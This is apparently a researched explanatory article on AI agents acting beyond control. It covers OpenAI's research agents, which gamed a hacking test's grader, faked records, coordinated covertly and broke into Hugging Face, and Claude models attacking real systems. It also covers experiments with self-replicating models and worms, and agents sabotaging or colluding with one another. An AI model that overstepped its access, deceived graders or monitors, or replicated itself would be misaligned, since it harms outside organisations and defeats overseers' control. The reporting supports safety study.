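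The following evening, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and created a folder, using the folder's name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, which OpenAI had never authorised. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

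| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Reached the internet and started the main board | |
| 10 July | Found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible | |
| 11 July | Got into Hugging Face's internal systems | |
| 12 July | Spread further and copied private data, although many agents had stopped at about 01:30 | Unclear; the investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs |
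| 13 July | Copied private code, then lost access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | | The two companies compared stolen credentials and found a match |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its agents' role |
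| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's website and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and it then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The broadcaster KQED points out that Hugging Face ended the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. During the clean-up on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in its systems.

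### How the agents divided the work

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to get around that check instead of simply submitting the flags. OpenAI's grader made no such check and did not read their records, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

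They looked for ways to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own records or tamper with the grader. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent that had the same task and a much larger reasoning budget. This agent became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

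Agents named an owner for each piece of work and posted HOLD or VETO to stop one another. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The system often worked badly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

Some experiments to learn how the grader worked required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters for these experiments looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

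The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, but the main coordinator did not run it. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another repeated the method and posted it. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing, and new coordinators assigned them to different parts of the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

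### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. About 60% seemed to be mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% mainly seeking solutions or records.

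OpenAI instead describes agents trying to steal solutions. The two motives overlap, but many agents already believed that their tasks had no solution to steal. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts that would help them fool the grader.

The figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the model that assigned them had also powered some of the attackers. The investigators noticed that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

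The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it saw this as social engineering. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, but they put a lot of work into deceiving the automated grader. About 7% of the records contain commands or results that agents had faked, all apparently small tests.

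OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and high scores strengthen the behaviour that led to them. If the scoring program gives a trick the same high score as an honest solution, training strengthens the trick too. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing inputs against it. The agent gained direct access to the library, copied it and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time anyway, which also earned a reward.

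Over many tasks, rewards like these could teach a model to look for an unapproved method whenever the approved one fails. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised this to leaving notes in anything they shared. The research model had also been in training while the first message board existed, and erasing the messages in July would not have removed a habit it had already learned.

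This explanation fits the evidence, but training an otherwise identical model without those rewards would be a stronger test. The setting also mattered. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted companies to give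 investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

### METR's earlier warning

Before the attack, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents operating on its own without any person's knowledge or approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, though METR expected this to change substantially within months.

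The podcast host Rob Wiblin stated the conclusion more strongly than METR's *Progress Report* (2026), omitting the report's "plausibly". The Hugging Face attack was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents. But for days OpenAI did not know that they were attacking another company.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

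In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. Only about 2% of the transcripts showed any such signs, so dividing seven runs by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of the risk.

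Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner company's test environment had left a connection open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Each run involved a single instance.

| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | No |
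| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Everything was simulated, despite strong evidence against this | No; the session timed out |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The internet was a replica, until it realised that its target was real | Yes |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth | Not yet analysed in depth |

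In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It later concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

Mythos 5 was the main reason. When Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% of the evidence as real. Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs of a real system, the model said its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It abandoned its original way of publishing the package only when a message plainly stated that it had reached the public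 internet.

A model's claim that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well if it knew it was not in one. Such claims can also mislead safeguards. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

The internal research model stopped without being prompted, which made it look more trustworthy, but it kept attacking in most replays. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so those rates may not carry over to real systems.

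Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. In this case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Whether the agents were "rogue"

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected to headlines about a rogue agent. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On this view, the agents cheated on a hacking test, and OpenAI had not contained them properly. The shared store and the decision to continue after the June alert support the claim about poor containment.

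Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. OpenAI had told them to use one specified flaw in one program, and many recognised that they were going beyond that instruction. Woodward's description fits the Anthropic incidents somewhat better, because those models had instructions to attack and no clear limits on their targets. Even so, Anthropic now thinks the models behaved recklessly.

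Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they rebelled, and whether OpenAI lost control of them depends on the definition. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered this the first real-world case of loss of control. It meets the UN panel's definition, which includes temporary losses, but not Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires recovery to be extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and OpenAI began stopping the test less than six hours after the alert on 19 July.

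### A warning shot and a lawsuit

Even an attack that people could stop may be a warning of an unstoppable one. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the story of Sable, called the attack a warning shot "to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). OpenAI also called it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. Cotra warned that it might be the last one we get, in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

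Proposed responses to these incidents differ. Soares thinks that stopping the development of smarter models will probably require global cooperation, while OpenAI plans to continue with stronger isolation, more monitoring and changes to training. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) cites researchers who say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's account of training supports this view, because a model that has learned to look for unapproved methods will also look for holes in the next sandbox.

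On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

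Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Another case had become public in September, when *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents support that claim, but a widespread problem is also easier to foresee. The suit does not depend on whether the agents were "rogue", since Bonta blames OpenAI both for how its models behaved and for failing to contain them. The 27 June alert may matter more, because it showed staff an earlier version of the message board almost two weeks before the attack.

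### What was missing from a takeover

In the Hugging Face attack, many agents coordinated and gained access to outside systems, and takeover scenarios require both. The agents had related tasks and mostly ran on the same model, so their cooperation does not show that agents working for rival companies would side with each other.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. But the board allowed later agents to use their work. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store, and used them to regain administrator access.

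The agents also gained few resources of their own. They used some outside systems as relays and storage, but they still ran on OpenAI's hardware and stopped when their runs ended. One Claude model, Mythos 5, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but failed to get any.

The investigators also did not report a long-term aim. In the labelled sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, much as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. But some agents ended their own runs to help others cheat, which is the opposite of self-preservation. Many of those agents thought they had already failed, so they may have had little to lose.

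The agents could have kept going after OpenAI intervened only if they had at least one working copy of a model on a machine that OpenAI could not switch off. OpenAI's account describes no theft of weights, and Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself to an outside system in any of its first three incidents.

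## Experiments and forecasts on models that copy themselves

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) describes how AI agents that nobody controls might multiply. A year earlier, METR had introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities this would require. In this scenario, capable models first spread beyond their developers because someone steals the weights or a company publishes them. Some agents built on these models then end up running without human control. They earn money or steal computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. Eventually there are enough of them to do serious harm.

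Sable has to escape from Galvanic before it can multiply, but METR's scenario can begin without an escape, because the first rogue agent might be a free model that a hobbyist downloads, connects to a payment account and leaves running.

### Paying for the hardware

METR estimated that rogue agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud. They could use the money to rent H100s, processors that many data centres use for AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, renting 10,000 would cost $219 million to $350 million a year, about what the fraud might bring in.

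An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing power one instance needs, 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 instances at most. That is a tiny fraction of his 317 million, but a criminal organisation with that many members would be enormous.

A single agent needs less money. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a model that fits on one A100, an older processor, costs $24 to $48 a day to run. The agent has to earn more than that, after losses from frozen accounts and failed schemes, before it can pay for a second copy.

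METR thought the authorities would struggle to shut such a population down, because agents that were good at computer security could run in hidden clusters. The agents might, for example, rent machines from 50 companies in 20 countries, using a different name each time. They would look to each company like an ordinary customer running an AI model. Investigators who found one cluster might learn little about the others, and the agents in any cluster they missed could pay for replacements. To shut the population down, investigators would have to find most of the clusters faster than the agents could rebuild them.

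METR researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents were likely to reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Competition is one good reason to doubt that they would. By the time an agent can run a fraud business by itself, human criminals will have agents too, along with bank accounts and accomplices, and banks will use AI to catch them all, so a rogue agent may not be able to capture the 5% share. On the other hand, a rogue agent has no owner who wants a profit, so it could spend everything it earns on growth.

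In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a 2025 variant of the *AI 2027* scenario, the agents succeed. It departs from the original in mid-2026 and describes a more chaotic world in which many agents support themselves outside anyone's control. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes what researchers at Anthropic wrote in October of that year: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

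### Copying a persona without its weights

An agent might also spread without moving its weights, a possibility that people began discussing in 2026. Its persona and memory may fit in a few pages of text, and its harness is an ordinary program. The agent could copy all three to a rented computer, where the harness would call a model that a company already runs. The users who made spores in 2025 did much the same thing by hand.

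The largest model in the experiments by Air and colleagues takes up about 119 gigabytes, while a persona's instructions might take up less space than a photograph. A copy without weights also needs no expensive processor, and its abilities improve whenever the company improves the model it runs on.

It also depends on that company, which can close the account or change the model so that the persona no longer comes through. Open-weight models weaken this safeguard because many companies may offer the same model, so an agent that loses one account can try another provider. It might also switch to a different model, keeping its notes and stated aims but losing some of its habits and abilities.

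Air and colleagues treat text that spreads between AI applications as "a different threat model from models copying themselves". The experiments below mostly concern copies of a model's weights.

### The first copying tests

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when given a harness and told to replicate. According to the blogger bernardogv, in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in 50% of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%.

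The paper's title refers to a limit that many AI safety statements say developers should not cross, but the task was fairly easy. The models copied files within a system they could already use and started a second instance, which took about 30 steps of ordinary command-line work. They did not have to earn money, break into anything or avoid detection. The team also ran only a few trials.

In 2025 the team tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the destination. These tests showed that a model could do the copying, but not whether it could gain access to a machine.

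In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. It breaks self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

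The institute (AISI) found that models did well at tasks such as finding their way around a cloud company's website, and worse at setting themselves up on new machines and staying there. It used simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. It reasoned that a model that fails some of these tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

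Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will meet it if the attempts are independent. Repeated failure does little harm when an agent is installing software, but a cloud company may close an account after the first suspicious payment.

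Meanwhile, AI companies were giving self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers entirely in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

### Hacking and copying in one run

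In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published what they believed was the first test in which a model broke into a machine and installed a full copy of itself there. The researchers told an agent on one machine to break into a second, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

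The four open-weight models copied their own weights. The weights of Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave these models the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead.

| Model | Weights it installed | Gained full control of the target | Produced a working copy | Working copies, with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 36% | 0% | 0% |
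| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The third and fourth columns leave out runs in which the model refused. Opus 4.6's 81% is therefore 29 successes in 36 runs. It measures how well Opus could break in and install another model's weights. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs but refused another 46. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy.

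Claude Opus 4 took over the target every time but rarely managed to move the weights and start the model. Most of Claude's improvement over the next nine months came in that second stage, where RepliBench had also found models weak.

Refusals offered some protection, but they were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on later targets. Describing the task as a contest or a safety test could get around the refusals. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safety training, so an attacker would not need to reword the task.

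The researchers then tested whether copies could make copies. When they started Qwen3.5-122B from an earlier copy, it copied itself in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. These figures again exclude refusals. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and the copies then spread to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, after which the researchers stopped it.

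These targets were easy. The researchers gave each one a single simple flaw, told the agent where to find it and left out the usual defences. They also stored login details where real websites seldom keep them. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

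Another expert, Watkins, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that large models are harder to copy. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network should attract attention, and a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to copy itself around. Watkins worries more about human attackers using AI.

Air and colleagues reply that AI companies routinely move large models. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while a 2024 estimate they cite says a typical organisation takes ten days to notice an intrusion. Both sides are partly right. A law firm might quickly notice an unexplained 119-gigabyte transfer, but it probably has no machine that could run the model. Most machines that could run it are in places where such transfers look normal.

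The researchers think finding suitable machines would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Few servers on the open internet have powerful enough processors, and an agent would have to find one it could break into. They did not test whether a model could do this.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, use a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws they exploit. A team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different approach for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026).

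The worm was released in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and spread to an average of 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

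Most small devices cannot run a language model. When the worm reached a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent queries to a machine that had the model. The figure of 20.4 therefore refers to copies of the agent program, not of the model's weights. Defenders could disable many of those copies by finding the machines that ran the model, though there might be several.

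The model runs on a single processor, and earlier studies had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues compensated for much of this weakness with an elaborate harness that broke the job into stages and supplied technical information when the model needed it. A test with a simple harness may therefore underestimate what a determined person could get the same model to do.

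The team had planted common flaws in the network and deliberately did nothing to help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed. Familiar defences would still work, such as fixing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords and cutting infected machines off from the network.

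People built this worm and set it the task of spreading, so the experiment is closer to a cyberattack than to an AI escaping by its own choice. The two could be hard to tell apart later, because a worm with its own model and stolen hardware could keep spreading after its creator abandoned it or went to prison. METR's rogue agents could start this way.

### Television boxes and imitation devices

Badly secured household devices are cheaper and more common than data-centre processors. In October 2026, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. They based this on separate tests, none of which covered the whole process.

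| Question | Result | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small model set up AI on unfamiliar hardware? | A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware | Access to the hardware |
| Can cheap devices run a larger model together? | A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second | The boxes, already connected |
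| Can an AI spread through a network of small devices? | GLM-5.2 reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | Devices that required no login, and a separate server for GLM-5.2 |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the TV boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 for all 15. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so each ran a piece of it.

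The speed is a serious limit. At 0.39 tokens a second, writing 10,000 tokens takes about seven hours. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to find another set of boxes, get into them and install the model, it would need about three days, not counting the time to read anything or move the files.

Smaller models are faster but less dependable. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, fast enough to produce 10,000 tokens in 13 minutes. But when Saxton listed three devices the model was allowed to control and then asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model issued a command to switch it on. It passed six of eight checks. This was a very small test, with six prompts on one evening, but it illustrates how hard it is to find a model that is both small enough and good enough.

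In the spreading test, the eight "devices" were cloud computers imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other machines, copy the program to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 was too big to run on these machines, so it directed the work from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas the danger Zhou and Freeman describe comes from having no central point to switch off.

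Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Later copies did better when earlier ones left them notes. According to Nolan, first-generation copies completed the set-up task 45% of the time, compared with 84% for the best later generation. A population of copies might therefore get better at spreading even if its weights never change.

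### When copies outnumber removals

A population of AI copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. The same condition applies to the seeds that chatbot users shared.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. Suppose 100 copies each set up one more every three days. At the end of each three-day round, defenders remove some share of all the copies, old and new. In the table, a lasting successor is one that survives long enough to start copying itself.

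| Share removed every three days | Lasting successors per copy | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 102,400 | 105 million |
| 25% | 3 | About 5,800 | About 333,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.67 | About 11 | About 1 |

The growth in the first row could not continue for long, because the copies would run out of devices they could get into. The other rows are more useful because they show the effect of removing copies. Removing a quarter of them every three days only slows the growth. To eliminate them, defenders have to remove more than half every three days until none are left, but they do not have to find every copy at once.

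Making new devices harder to reach also helps. If updates protected half of the vulnerable devices and each copy then took six days to make a successor, defenders would only have to remove about 29% of the copies every three days to stop the growth. But few people think about the security of their television box, so updates may be slow to arrive.

A copy that needs many devices is also fragile. If a model runs across 15 boxes and each has a 1% chance per day of being unplugged, the chance of losing at least one within three days is 36%. Losing one would stop the copy unless another box held a spare of the missing piece. Meanwhile, the copy would have to capture 15 more boxes to reproduce.

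Doubling times could be much shorter on better hardware. In a network full of planted flaws, the Toronto worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, an average doubling time of 38 hours. Palisade's copies took an hour or less to set up. If they could have kept finding targets at that pace, defenders removing copies by hand would have had little chance of keeping up, and the number of copies would have depended mostly on the supply of suitable machines.

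### What the experiments leave in dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called Anthropic's experiment "engineered to succeed" and argued that the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread and that the target machines needed no password.

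According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become capable enough.

Kurtzer is right that the spreading test involved no hacking, which is why Zhou and Freeman treat its success rate as an upper bound. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. He is also right that the test didn't show self-replication, if the term means that a model installs a working copy of itself, because GLM-5.2 stayed on its own server. But Palisade's Qwen models had broken into machines and installed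 their own weights five months earlier, so his criticism is stronger against this study than against the general claim that models can copy themselves.

The objection about instructions applies to all of these experiments, which measured whether a model could replicate when told to. Air and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether models would replicate without being told to. In one study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had control of a computer cluster. In another, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents that described plans to make it comply with harmful requests. It then took a staged opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

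AISI, by contrast, saw no models spontaneously try to copy themselves in its tests, although success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models seem to try mainly when something in the situation prompts them. That is reassuring about an agent booking a holiday, but less so about one that has learned to look for unapproved methods whenever it gets stuck, or about a worm whose creator can tell it to spread.

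Zhou and Freeman also forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one should match GLM-5.2's performance in the spreading test by the end of 2026, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate. A fair test of the forecast would give a model with no more than 30 billion parameters the same eight devices and check whether it reaches all of them about as often as GLM-5.2 did.

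Palisade's results give some reason to think this is achievable, since Qwen3.6-27B is under that size and completed the whole process in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. But the machines it copied itself from and to both had powerful processors. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test would still have to run on the devices it was spreading to, and a model with 26 billion parameters needed 15 television boxes to produce roughly one word every three seconds.

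## Whether copies of one model act together

Karnofsky's 317 million AIs could overpower humanity only if they took the same side, and he does not explain why they would. They might do so because they would all be copies of one model. But in August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which copies of one model sabotaged each other.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment prompted by something researchers saw in real use. In each run, they started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told all three to rewrite the same Python program, which was on a fourth machine. Each instance was told to use a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and did 120 runs for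 each model.

Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and they fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

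Some runs ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some ended because all but one agent refused to take part. In others, the agents agreed a truce or never settled the matter. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent locked the others out before relenting. Agents that made peace often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

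In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest, without waiting for a human, to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the others gave up the languages their users had asked for. This agreement stopped the fighting but did little or nothing for human control, because the copies had decided among themselves to drop two of their three instructions.

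The experiment shows that agents can fight even when they share the same weights. It compared only versions of Claude, so it cannot show whether agents from different companies would have fought more or less.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) would call this *conflict*, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The paper distinguishes it from *miscoordination*, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. Anthropic found all three among copies of Claude. For example, it asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together. Agents running on the older models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but these often clashed and few made it into the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided such clashes mainly by staying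 out of their teammates' files.

### Cartels and protected colleagues

The agents colluded in a pricing game, where three to eight of them sold goods that cost them all the same amount and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they watched a public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny.

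AI systems don't have to be copies of one model, or even language models, to act together. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, although the programs had no way to communicate, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Sellers that compete repeatedly can each earn more by keeping prices high than by starting a price war. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can therefore be an equilibrium among self-interested agents, where none of them gains by breaking it alone.

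Training affects how readily a model does this. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by the company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, had proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced Claude's cartels and lies in this test partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

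Some studies of secret collusion test ability more than inclination. In one condition of *Colosseum* (2026), agents are told that they belong to a secret coalition and should mislead everyone else. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents more choice by offering two players in a game a private channel or secret hints, which they get only if both agree. Letting each agent choose between a copy of itself and a different model as its partner would directly test whether shared weights matter.

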